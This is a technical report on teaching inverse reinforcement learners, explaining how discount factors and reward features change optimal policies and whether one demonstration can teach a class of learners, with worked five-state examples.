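# Teaching inverse reinforcement learners that differ in discount factor or reward features

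## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three IRL algorithms and two reasons to want them: an apprentice who recovers an expert's reward can learn the expert's skill, and a scientist may want to know which reward a natural system is maximising.

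A teacher who knows the reward can choose demonstrations that help an inverse reinforcement learner infer it quickly. The best choice depends on how the learner reasons, so the same demonstrations may not suit a whole class if its learners reason differently. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Melo and Lopes (2021) asked whether a single demonstration can teach a sequential task to such a class. One of their practical examples is a class of pupils adding two-digit numbers, some of whom can remember the carried digit while others need to write it down.

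### States, actions and discounted reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of arriving in each state after a given action in a given state), a reward r(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The discount factor γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. A reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

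A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. That sum splits into the reward of the present state and the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so

v = r + γPv.

Here v and r are column vectors with one entry per state, and row s of the matrix P gives the probability of each next state when an agent in state s follows the policy. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. So for a fixed policy, values are weighted sums of rewards, and most IRL methods use this fact.

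The optimal policy for a reward r, written π*(r), has the highest value from every state. If two actions tie for best in some state, π*(r) takes each with equal probability. This convention matters because ties cause most of the difficulties later in the report.

Melo and Lopes illustrate this with an example that has five states and two actions, a and b. States 3, 4 and 5 are absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The table gives the target reward, r*, which the teacher wants learners to acquire.

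| State | a leads to | b leads to | Reward r* | Value at γ = 0.9 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 16.2 | a |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18 | b |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | either |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 20 | either |

We compute the values backwards, starting from state 5, which gives a reward of 2 at every step forever and so has value 2 × 10 = 20. State 3 has value 10 and state 4 has value 0. In state 2, action a yields 0.9 × 0 = 0 and b yields 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the agent takes b. In state 1, a yields 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and b yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it takes a. The agent gives up a reward of 1 one step away for a reward of 2 two steps away, and this choice depends on γ.

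### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Removing the reward column and the two columns derived from it leaves a rewardless MDP. An IRL learner receives this MDP and examples of behaviour, and has to infer the missing rewards.

No amount of observed behaviour can identify the reward uniquely. If the reward is zero in every state, all policies have the same return, so the observed policy is optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards no longer make every policy optimal in maximum-entropy models, where the agent's objective also includes a bonus for acting randomly. The learners here maximise discounted reward without this bonus, so the problem still applies to them.

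Less trivial rewards also fit the demonstrations. Multiplying r* by three and adding seven in every state does not change the ranking of policies, because the added sevens have the same total value under any policy. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, mentions a subtler case based on potentials. Each state s is given any number h(s), and the agent receives an extra reward of γh(s′) − h(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. Along an endless path, the discounted extras cancel in pairs and leave only −h of the starting state. This total is the same for every path from that state, so the extras cannot change the agent's choices.

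The usual response is to aim for a reward that is policy-equivalent to the true reward r*, rather than for r* itself. Two rewards r and r′ are policy-equivalent if they have the same optimal policy, π*(r) = π*(r′), in a given MDP with a given discount factor. This is stricter than requiring the reward to make the observed policy optimal. The zero reward does that, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so it is not policy-equivalent to r*.

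An apprentice often needs only to perform about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Recovering the reward matters more when it will be used in a new environment. According to *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), even unlimited feedback in a single MDP leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and a teacher can reduce that ambiguity by choosing informative environments as well as informative examples.

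Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the reward is linear in known features, and most later work on teaching does the same. A feature is a measured property of a state. Put the features of each state in a row, stack the rows into a matrix Φ, and the reward is

r = Φw,

where w is a column of weights, one per feature. In a delivery task from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), the features record whether the agent crosses mud, recharges its battery or takes an action, and the weights stand in the proportion −3, 3.5 and −1. Leaving discounting aside, a patch of mud costs as much as three extra actions, so the agent should accept a detour of two actions and refuse a detour of four. In the five-state example one can simply give each state its own feature. Then Φ is the identity matrix, and the weights are the rewards themselves. Two learners may well use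 different features for the same states.

### From a demonstrated action to an inequality

A demonstration D is a set of state-action pairs, each of which presents an action as optimal in its state. Suppose it contains the pair (s, a). Write p(s, a) for the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s. If a is optimal, then for every other action b

r(s) + γp(s, a)v ≥ r(s) + γp(s, b)v.

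The reward r(s) stands on both sides, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. It cancels, and for any positive γ the factor γ cancels too:

(p(s, a) − p(s, b))v ≥ 0.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition from this cancellation. The inequality concerns only the value of where the two actions lead. To get a statement about rewards, substitute v = (I − γP)⁻¹r:

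(p(s, a) − p(s, b))(I − γP)⁻¹r ≥ 0.

With r = Φw, this becomes an inequality on the weights. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) derive it in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* from feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent expects to accumulate. The weighted sum of the demonstrated action's feature counts must be at least as large as that of any other action.

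Take the pair (2, b) in the five-state example. It implies v(5) ≥ v(4), and since both states are absorbing, r(5) ≥ r(4). The pair (1, a) implies v(2) ≥ v(3). An agent in state 2 collects r(2) and then moves to state 5 for good, so at γ = 0.9 its value is r(2) + 9r(5), and the inequality becomes

r(2) + 9r(5) ≥ 10r(3).

The target reward satisfies it, with 18 against 10.

The last step, turning v(2) into rewards, required knowing that the agent goes from state 2 to state 5. In general, P depends on the teacher's policy, so a learner who wants inequalities on the reward needs the complete policy, or at least a way to sample from it. Melo and Lopes object that this requirement is unrealistic, and it also defeats much of the purpose of a short demonstration.

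### Solving for the values first

Their remedy is to stop at the inequality on values. The learner solves for v and works out the reward afterwards. It maximises the sum of v(s) over all states, subject to two kinds of constraint:

- (p(s, a) − p(s, b))v ≥ ε, for every demonstrated pair (s, a) and every other action b;
- 0 ≤ v(s) − γ max p(s, b)v ≤ Rmax, for every state s, with the maximum taken over all actions b.

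The quantity in the middle of the second line is the reward, so the learner reads it straight off the solution:

r(s) = v(s) − γ max p(s, b)v.

This is the value equation rearranged for an agent that acts optimally everywhere. The margin ε is a small positive number that requires each demonstrated action to be strictly better than the alternatives, which rules out constant rewards, including zero. The bound Rmax keeps the values finite. Many rewards still satisfy the constraints, and the objective selects among them by making every state as valuable as the demonstration allows.

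As written, the first constraint cannot be satisfied where two actions have identical outcomes. Both actions in state 3 lead back to state 3, so a demonstrated pair there would require 0 ≥ ε. The constraint has to skip such comparisons. The upper bound on the reward contains a maximum, which makes the problem non-linear. Lopes and Melo's 2019 version instead caps each value at Rmax/(1 − γ). This gives a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear inequalities and can be solved quickly with standard methods, but some recovered rewards can exceed Rmax.

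Now give the learner D = {(1, a), (2, b)}, with γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 1. No value can exceed 10, which is a reward of 1 for ever. State 5 reaches that ceiling, and state 4 has to stay one lower, at 9. State 2 reaches the ceiling too, by way of state 5, which holds state 3 down to 9. Nothing restrains state 1. The solution is

v = (10, 10, 9, 9, 10), with reward r = (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 1).

The learned reward is a poor reconstruction of r* = (0, 0, 1, 0, 2). It gives states 3 and 4 the same reward, and state 1 as much as state 5. But it is policy-equivalent to the target. Under it, the best action in state 1 is a, because v(2) exceeds v(3), and the best action in state 2 is b, because v(5) exceeds v(4). The error in states 3 and 4 does not change the best policy because no state offers a choice between them.

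### Choosing the demonstration

Machine teaching is the search for the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner will acquire a particular target. The teacher knows the answer and knows how the learner draws conclusions. For an IRL learner, write r(D) for the reward that it recovers from D. The teacher then looks for the demonstration of least effort such that

π*(r(D)) = π*(r*).

Melo and Lopes measure teaching effort as the number of demonstrated pairs divided by the number of states, so the effort for the demonstration above is 2/5 = 0.4.

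Both pairs are necessary. Without (1, a), the learner's solution is v = (10, 10, 10, 9, 10). States 2 and 3 look equally good to the learner, so it picks a or b at random in state 1. Without (2, b), states 4 and 5 look equally good, so a learner in state 2 ends up half the time in state 4, where r* is zero.

A person can find the answer by inspection when there are five states, but trying every subset of pairs is impractical when there are five hundred. Cakmak and Lopes gave the first algorithm for finding it. In their motivating example, a teacher wants to convey a preference for shaded roads, using a map with a destination and three possible starting points. The teacher's optimal route from the first starting point follows the shaded road and reveals the preference. The optimal route from the second reveals nothing, and the one from the third reveals only something about the lengths of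 the roads.

Their algorithm scores a demonstration by the volume of weight space it rules out. Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, which is one side of a flat boundary through the origin. To estimate volume, the algorithm samples weight vectors at random and counts how many satisfy every inequality so far. It then picks the demonstration that would eliminate the most of them. On four small navigation tasks, a learner given random demonstrations needed about 16 times as many as one taught by the algorithm to reach similar performance in two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

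In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) found a flaw in the volume measure. If two actions tie for best and the teacher demonstrates both, the two resulting inequalities point in opposite directions and together amount to an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm stops as if nothing remained to teach, even though the slice may contain many different rewards.

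They replaced volume with what they call the behavioural equivalence class. A policy's class is the set of all reward weights under which the policy is optimal, and a demonstration's class is the set of weights under which the demonstrated actions are optimal. Each class is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each comparison between an optimal action and an alternative. A demonstration is sufficient when its class equals that of the whole policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same idea to turn demonstrations into constraints on the reward, with people as the learners.

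Most of the half-spaces turn out to be superfluous. Brown and Niekum work through a grid of six cells in which the top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. The weight w₀ applies to white cells and w₁ to the grey one. The teacher's policy, starting from the top right, goes the long way round to avoid the grey cell. Six cells and four actions produce a long list of inequalities, but at γ = 0.9 two of them define the class:

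−w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

White cells therefore cannot have a positive reward, and if their reward is negative, the grey cell's must be at least 2.539 times as negative. This factor is 1 + γ² + γ³, which comes from comparing the two routes step by step. A demonstration from a less informative starting cell shows only that the grey cell's reward is no higher than a white cell's, so the two could be equal.

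A linear program tests whether an inequality is redundant by minimizing its left-hand side subject to the other inequalities. If the minimum is not below zero, the others imply the inequality, and it can be left out. In the grid, the requirement that the grey weight w₁ not be positive is redundant because w₁ is at most 2.539w₀ and w₀ is at most zero.

The teacher then needs a set of demonstrations that together produce every inequality on the short list. This is the set cover problem, and Brown and Niekum solve it greedily, each time adding the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. They compared their algorithm with the volume method on 20 random grids of 81 cells and eight features. Even with ten million samples, the volume method chose 8.45 pairs on average, left the learner with a wrong action in 18.6% of states and ran for almost three hours. The set-cover method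 chose 17.16 pairs, left the learner with a wrong action in 0.7% of states and took under a second. The volume method chose fewer pairs because it left out some that the learner needed. Brown and Niekum overstate one guarantee, that the greedy choice comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest demonstration. That factor applies to how much a fixed number of greedy picks will cover, compared with the best choice of the same size. The number of picks needed to cover everything can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the list.

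They also claim that any non-constant reward in the policy's equivalence class causes no loss in the learner's performance, but this can fail when actions tie. The learner who saw only (2, b) has the reward (1, 1, 1, 0.9, 1), which is not constant. This reward belongs to the class because it satisfies r(5) ≥ r(4) and also r(2) + 9r(5) ≥ 10r(3), with exactly 10 on each side. But the learner now splits its choices evenly in state 1, which under r* is worth 0.9 × (18 + 10)/2 = 12.6, while the optimal policy gets 16.2. Membership in the class therefore does not guarantee optimal performance for rewards on its boundary. The margin ε in Melo and Lopes's program keeps the learner off the boundary, but only for the pairs that the teacher demonstrates.

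### One demonstration for a whole class

Suppose now that the teacher faces L learners. Learner i has its own rewardless MDP, with its own transition probabilities and its own discount factor γᵢ, and all of them solve the program above. Write rᵢ(D) for the reward that learner i recovers from D, and πᵢ*(r) for the policy that is optimal for r in learner i's MDP. The class-teaching problem is to find the demonstration D with the least effort such that

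πᵢ*(rᵢ(D)) = πᵢ*(r*) for every learner i.

The left-hand side is learner i's behaviour after it infers a reward from the demonstration, and the right-hand side is its behaviour if given the target reward r* directly. The condition requires each learner to end up with the right behaviour under r* for its own circumstances. The learners need not store the same reward or behave alike. For example, only a pupil with a poor memory needs to write down the carried digit.

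IRL differs from most other teaching because the teacher wants to convey a reward but can show only actions, and how those actions relate to the reward depends on the learner's own MDP. In classification, the teacher shows labelled examples, and the labels are the concept itself. Melo and Lopes cite earlier results on estimation and classification in which one common set of examples always worked for a mixed class, though it sometimes had to be longer. In IRL, there may be no set of demonstrations that works for the whole class.

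It also assumes that the teacher knows r* and has an exact model of every learner, which Melo and Lopes concede may be unrealistic, especially when the learners are people. Any failure under these favorable assumptions comes from the learners' differences rather than from the teacher's ignorance.

Teaching a class of identical learners is no harder than teaching one. Thirty copies of the learner with γ = 0.9 can share the demonstrations {(1, a), (2, b)} at an effort of 0.4, while thirty separate lessons would take a total effort of 12. This saving is not guaranteed when the learners have different discount factors or reward features.

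## How the discount factor changes the optimal policy

Keep the rewards of the five-state example fixed and change only γ. In state 1, action b leads in one step to a reward of 1 forever, and action a leads in two steps to a reward of 2 forever, so

value of a = 2γ²/(1 − γ), and value of b = γ/(1 − γ).

The first value is 2γ times the second, so, as Melo and Lopes note, a is the better action when 2γ > 1. The optimal action changes at γ = ½, where both actions are worth 1.

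| γ | Value of a in state 1 | Value of b in state 1 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.2 | 9 | a |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | a |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | b |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | b |

So the same reward function has two different optimal policies, depending on γ. Two agents act differently when a switching point, a value of γ at which the optimal policy changes, lies between their discount factors. The size of the gap between the factors is a poor guide: agents with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 take opposite actions in state 1, while agents with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 behave identically. Near the switching point the choice hardly matters, since at γ = 0.51, a is worth 1.06 and b is worth 1.04.

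In state 2, b is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) and a is worth 0, so b is best for every positive γ. At γ = 0, all actions tie in every state, because only the current state's reward counts and the agent receives it whichever action it takes. From here on, γ is positive.

### Finitely many switching points

A larger MDP can have many switching points, but only finitely many. For a fixed policy, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. By Cramer's rule, each entry of v is a ratio of two determinants that are polynomials in γ, so the policy's value at each state is a rational function of γ. The difference between two policies' values at a state is therefore also rational. Unless that difference is zero for every γ, its numerator has finitely many roots, and the ranking of the two policies at that state can change only at those roots. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so it has finitely many possible switching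 points.

The optimal policy stays the same between neighbouring switching points on the list and above the last one. At each switching point, two or more actions tie. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. In the five-state example, the Blackwell-optimal policy takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and any γ above ½ yields it.

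It is tempting to picture a single switch from impatient to patient behaviour, but the optimal policy can also change and change back. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example with three actions in the starting state:

- a₁ gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1.
- a₂ gives nothing immediately, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
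- a₃ gives nothing immediately, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The value of a₂ exceeds 1 only when γ is between ¼ and ½. A very impatient agent gives little weight to the 6 and takes the 1. A moderately patient agent chooses a₂ because it values the 6 and gives much less weight to the loss of 8 that follows. A patient agent counts the loss almost in full and chooses a₁. So agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both choose a₁, while an agent with γ = 0.4 chooses a₂.

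The value of action a₃ equals 1 at γ = ¾ and is lower everywhere else. Action a₁ is optimal for every γ from ½ upwards, but at ¾ it ties with a₃, which is not Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which *every* optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Here that threshold is ¾. They observe that earlier work often overlooked the difference between this threshold and the point from which one particular policy remains optimal.

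They also show that the switching points can lie anywhere. For any even number of chosen points, they construct an MDP in which the optimal action switches between two actions at each point. Six states are enough for switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In that MDP, agents with γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 take one action, and agents with γ = 0.3 and 0.7 take the other.

### How close to 1 the last switch can be

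Two agents whose discount factors are both above the Blackwell threshold have the same optimal policy, but the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1. If state 5 in the five-state example gives a reward R, slightly more than 1, instead of 2, then a is worth Rγ²/(1 − γ) and the switch moves to γ = 1/R. The threshold is then about 0.99 for R = 1.01, and it approaches 1 as R does.

Any general bound must therefore depend on how finely the rewards can differ. The usual assumption is that rewards are integers with absolute value at most W and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such bound that needs no further assumption about the structure of the MDP, but it is extremely conservative. In the five-state example, where n = 5, W = 2 and M = 1, the true threshold is ½, while their formula guarantees only that the threshold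 is below 1 − η, with η about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain a much tighter bound, which also covers games in which two players take turns. They state it for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls towards 0 as γ rises towards 1. At the Blackwell threshold,

ρ ≥ 1/(4WMⁿ⁻¹C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. In the five-state example C = 20, so ρ is at least 1/160 and the threshold is at most 160/161, or about 0.994. That is still well above ½, but it is a number that someone could use.

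The improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. Earlier proofs compared every policy with every other. Allamigeon and colleagues show that the threshold is always a root of a polynomial that compares two policies differing in only one state. These polynomials have lower degrees and smaller coefficients, which keeps their roots further from γ = 1.

Much of the remaining caution in the bound is unavoidable when transitions are random. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a chain of n states in which the agent can either stay at the start with no penalty or take a penalty to try to advance. Each advance succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With five states, a penalty of 1 and M = 2, four advances in a row have a probability of 1/16, so trying is worthwhile only if γ⁴/(1 − γ) > 16, which requires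 γ above about 0.95. With M = 10, γ must be above about 0.9999. In general, the threshold in this family approaches 1 as fast as the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ in the bound allows, leaving only the binomial factor unexplained. The gap between the bound and the examples is wider for deterministic tasks. The bound allows 1/ρ to grow exponentially with n, but in the hardest deterministic examples that Allamigeon and colleagues could construct, the exponent grows only like the cube root of n log n.

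*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related argument for a finite collection of tasks that each end after a limited number of steps. Any γ above the largest of the tasks' Blackwell thresholds is close enough to 1 for the whole collection. The argument requires a finite collection because the thresholds in an infinite one, such as the examples above with R ever closer to 1, may have no maximum below 1.

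### When the discount factor makes no difference

In some tasks γ has no effect on the optimal policy. The simplest are one-step choices, such as state 2 of the five-state example, where each action leads directly to an absorbing state. An action that leads to a state with reward R has value γR/(1 − γ). The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the same for every action, so the agent chooses the action with the largest R at any γ.

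The other important case is reaching a goal. Suppose transitions are deterministic, one absorbing state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and all other states give 0. A route that reaches the goal in k steps is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ). Since γ is less than 1, a smaller k gives a higher value, so the shortest path is optimal at every γ. An agent with γ = 0.01 values a distant goal far less than an agent with γ = 0.99 does, but both take the same route. The same holds if every step before the goal gives −1 and the goal itself gives 0, because this only subtracts 1 from every state's reward.

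A second goal is enough to make γ matter. If a goal with reward R₁ is k₁ steps away and a better one with reward R₂ is k₂ steps away, where k₂ > k₁, their values are equal when

γ = (R₁/R₂)^(1/(k₂ − k₁)).

In the five-state example, R₁ = 1, R₂ = 2 and the better goal is one step further away than the lesser one, so the optimal policy switches between them at a discount factor of ½. If the better goal were five steps further away, the switch would happen at about 0.87.

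Chance can also make the optimal policy depend on the discount factor, even with a single goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the agent can get there in two ways. A safe route takes three steps and always succeeds, so it is worth γ³. A gamble takes one step and succeeds with probability ½, and failure leaves the agent in a dead end, so it is worth γ/2. The two are equal when γ² = ½, at γ ≈ 0.71. At γ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.25 and the safe route 0.125, so the agent is impatient enough to accept a high risk of failure to save two steps. At γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.45 and the safe route 0.729, so the agent takes the safe route.

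The switch depends on the dead end, which forces the agent to weigh arriving early against the risk of never arriving. Randomness alone is not enough. If the agent could repeat a failed gamble from where it stands, the gamble's value V would satisfy V = γ(½ + ½V), so V = γ/(2 − γ). This is greater than γ³ at every γ below 1, so all agents would gamble.

Randomness can also move a switching point that already exists. Melo and Lopes consider a variant of the five-state example in which action a in state 1 succeeds only with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. Action a is then better if p > (1 − γ)/γ, or equivalently γ > 1/(1 + p). The switching point is ½ when a always succeeds, ⅔ when it succeeds half the time and about 0.91 when it succeeds one time in ten. The 2019 Lopes and Melo version gives a stricter condition, p > (1 − γ)/(γ(2γ − 1)). This must be an error, because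 at p = 1 it would put the switching point at about 0.71 instead of the ½ that the same paper derives for the original example. The stricter formula leaves out the one-step delay before b yields its reward.

### A test that needs no rewards

These examples all start from a known reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which environments allow γ to change the optimal policy for *some* reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, they study whether agents with many different rewards would tend to acquire power over their environment, so they needed to know how incentives change with γ. They say that a reward has an optimal policy shift at γ* if the set of optimal policies at γ* differs from the set for γ just below γ*.

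Their theorem applies to deterministic environments. Call the states that an agent can reach from s in one step the children of s. Some reward makes the optimal action at s₀ change with γ if and only if s₀ has children s₁ and s₁′, and s₁′ has a child s₂′ that is not a child of s₁, such that at least one of these conditions holds:

- s₂′ is not a child of s₀;
- neither s₁ nor s₁′ is a child of s₁.

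Some arrangement of the rewards must give the agent a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

The first condition describes something good that the agent can get only by waiting. In the five-state example, let s₀ be state 1, s₁ state 3, s₁′ state 2 and s₂′ state 5. State 5 is a child of state 2 but not of state 1 or state 3, so the condition holds, and the switch at ½ is an example of it.

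The second condition covers cases in which both options are one step away but the reward from one of them does not last. Suppose s₁ gives a reward of 1 and then leads to an absorbing state with zero reward, while s₁′ is absorbing and gives 0.5 at every step. Here s₂′ is s₁′, since an absorbing state is its own child. Without the shared factor γ, the options are worth 1 and 0.5/(1 − γ), which are equal at γ = ½.

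State 2 of the five-state example fails the test. Its children, states 4 and 5, lead only to themselves, so an agent that enters either one stays there forever and reaches no state that it could not have reached directly from state 2. The best action in state 2 is therefore the same for every positive γ, whatever the rewards.

The theorem establishes whether an environment has some reward for which the optimal policy changes with the discount factor, not whether a particular reward has this effect. Most grids of connected cells pass the test, yet with a reward for a single goal, their optimal policies do not change. In environments that pass, a high discount factor does not guarantee that the optimal policy has stopped changing. Turner and colleagues give an example in which three states have rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If the fourth state's reward is between γ and 1, the optimal policy will still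 change at a higher discount factor. They add that most rewards have their Blackwell-optimal policies when γ is close to 1.

Allamigeon and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal at a given γ exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. When the reward is known, one can therefore write the policy's values as functions of γ and test the inequality from the previous section, (p(s, a) − p(s, b))v ≥ 0, for each state s, its chosen action a and each alternative b. For the policy that takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, the test in state 1 is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ) ≥ 0, and the test in state 2 is 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 0. The second always holds and the first holds from ½ upwards, so the policy is optimal for exactly those discount factors. Before trying to share a demonstration, a teacher can first use this check to find which learners would follow the policy if given the target reward.

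### Three meanings of γ

Two agents may have different discount factors for quite different reasons, and the reason affects whether the less patient one is making a mistake.

The most familiar interpretation of γ is as a time preference. An agent with γ = 0.4 cares less about later rewards, so b is the right choice for it in state 1. Most of the literature uses this interpretation more for convenience than because of evidence about people. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that nobody has established fixed discounting as a suitable model of human preferences. From seven axioms of rational choice, it derives a more general rule in which the discount can depend on the state and action and can temporarily exceed 1, provided the agent discounts in the long run. In other models, the discount depends on the length of the delay, which matters for inferring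 rewards from people's choices.

One can also interpret γ as a survival probability. The agent then does not discount rewards, but at every step the task continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. The agent collects a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so its expected total reward equals the discounted sum. With γ = 0.4, an agent in state 1 has a 40% chance of reaching state 3 and a 16% chance of reaching state 5, so state 5 is the worse prospect even at twice the reward. Under this interpretation, γ is a fact about the world that someone could measure, and an agent with γ = 0.9 can expect to collect rewards for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, including the current one. A difference in γ is also equivalent to a difference in transition probabilities, because one could add a zero-reward absorbing state and let every action lead there with probability 1 − γ. If the risk of ending varies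 from state to state, a single γ no longer describes it.

The third reading treats the discount factor as a planning shortcut. The agent's true discount factor may be 0.9, but it plans with a smaller one because looking far ahead takes more computation. Choosing b at γ = 0.4 is then an error by the agent's own standards, because it gets 9 instead of 16.2. The class-teaching condition evaluates each learner against the policy that is optimal at the γ it plans with. This makes sense when γ represents preferences or survival probabilities, but here it would count the error as success.

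A short argument limits how bad such an error can be when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Let γ′ be the smaller factor and let all rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Replacing γ with γ′ lowers the value of the truly optimal policy by at most Rmax/(1 − γ) − Rmax/(1 − γ′). At γ′, the policy that the agent picks is worth at least as much as the truly optimal one. Going back to γ can only raise its value. So

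loss ≤ Rmax × (1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.4 and Rmax = 2, the bound is 16.7, and the actual loss in state 1 is 7.2. With γ′ = 0.6, the bound falls only to 15, although the loss is zero because no switching point lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The bound is loose because it depends only on the discount factors and the largest reward. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) replaces it with bounds that depend on the structure of the MDP, again for an agent with an accurate model. Some of the parameters in these bounds describe only the rewards, some only the transitions, and some how the two interact.

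If the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, planning with a γ smaller than its true one can improve its behaviour. Suppose the agent believes that b in state 2 leads to state 5, when both actions there lead to state 4. Planning with its true γ of 0.9, the agent takes a in state 1 and gets nothing. Planning with γ′ = 0.4, it takes b and gets 9, because it gives too little weight to the second step for the mistake to matter. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this effect with learning theory. They treat the planning horizon as a control on the complexity of the policies the agent can learn. A longer horizon leaves more room for the agent to overfit its plan to accidents in the data, while a shorter one ignores more of the future. Their bounds on the planning loss imply that a horizon shorter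 than the true one can be the better compromise when data are scarce.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) argues that earlier bounds of this sort are loose because they ignore the structure of the MDP, and so cannot show how that structure affects the best horizon. It adds structural parameters to the trade-off and extends it to agents that cannot observe the full state.

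## Whether learners with different discount factors can share a demonstration

Given the same target reward r*, a patient and an impatient learner may follow different policies, so a teacher who can show only actions has to decide whose actions to show. Melo and Lopes state in their Proposition 1 that if r* gives two learners different optimal policies, then in general no single demonstration leads both of them to a reward compatible with r*. A learner's reward is compatible if it makes that learner behave as r* would at the learner's own discount factor.

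### The argument against sharing

If the optimal policies differ, there is some state s₀ in which learner A should take action a₁ and learner B should take a₂. The teacher can include s₀ in the demonstration or leave it out, and Melo and Lopes argue that both options fail:

- If the demonstration includes (s₀, a₁), learner B acquires a reward that makes a₁ the best action, which is wrong for B. If it includes (s₀, a₂), learner A goes wrong in the same way.
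- If the demonstration leaves out s₀, both learners acquire rewards under which a₁ and a₂ tie. Neither then has the right policy, because each of them should prefer one action.

One of the classes they simulate has two learners in the five-state example, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.01. Under r* = (0, 0, 1, 0, 2), the patient learner should take a in state 1 and the impatient one should take b. Both should take b in state 2. The table shows the result of each demonstration that takes b in state 2. The last two columns give the value, under r*, of what each learner then does from state 1.

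| Demonstration | Both learners' choice in state 1 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, a), (2, b) | a | 16.2 | 0.0002 |
| (1, b), (2, b) | b | 9 | 0.0101 |
| (2, b) | a or b at random | 12.6 | 0.0052 |

In the first row, the patient learner recovers the values (10, 10, 9, 9, 10), as before. The impatient learner solves the same program with a ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01 and recovers (1.01, 1.01, 0.01, 0.01, 1.01). Both rank state 2 above state 3, so both take a. In the last row, states 2 and 3 look equally good to both learners. Showing both (1, a) and (1, b) does not help, because states 2 and 3 would each have to be worth at least ε more than the other, and the program would have no solution. So the proposition is correct for this class.

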